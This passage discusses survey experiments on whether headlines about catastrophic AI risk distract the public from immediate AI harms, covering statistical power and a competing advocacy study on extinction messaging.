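Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which still concerned them more. Participants saw different headlines at random, so apart from chance, the headlines must have caused the increase. Hoes called the existential danger "sci-fi doom" when she announced the results, so she had no obvious wish to defend the people who warn about it.

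An experiment that finds no distraction could still have missed a small one. For example, if it compared two groups of 1,000 people and half of one group worried about biased algorithms, a drop of one or two percentage points in the other group could easily go unnoticed, because chance alone often produces differences of up to about four points. A large distraction would be much harder to miss. Hoes was suitably careful in the University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

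Campaigners have a different reason to emphasize present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about extinction haven't produced lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death, and that messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise concern more. They cite their own message tests as evidence. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, an advocacy group, so they have practical experience of such campaigns but also a stake in the answer. Their claim is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's result, since a message about extinction can be unpopular without distracting people from present harms.

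Neither study can explain the behavior of AI researchers in the 1970s or 1980s. The participants were members of the public who had heard years of news about AI. They could worry about both kinds of harm without giving anything up, unlike a researcher choosing a next project. To test how researchers make that choice, an experimenter would have to give them different things to read, offer them funding for either kind of work, and record which they took.
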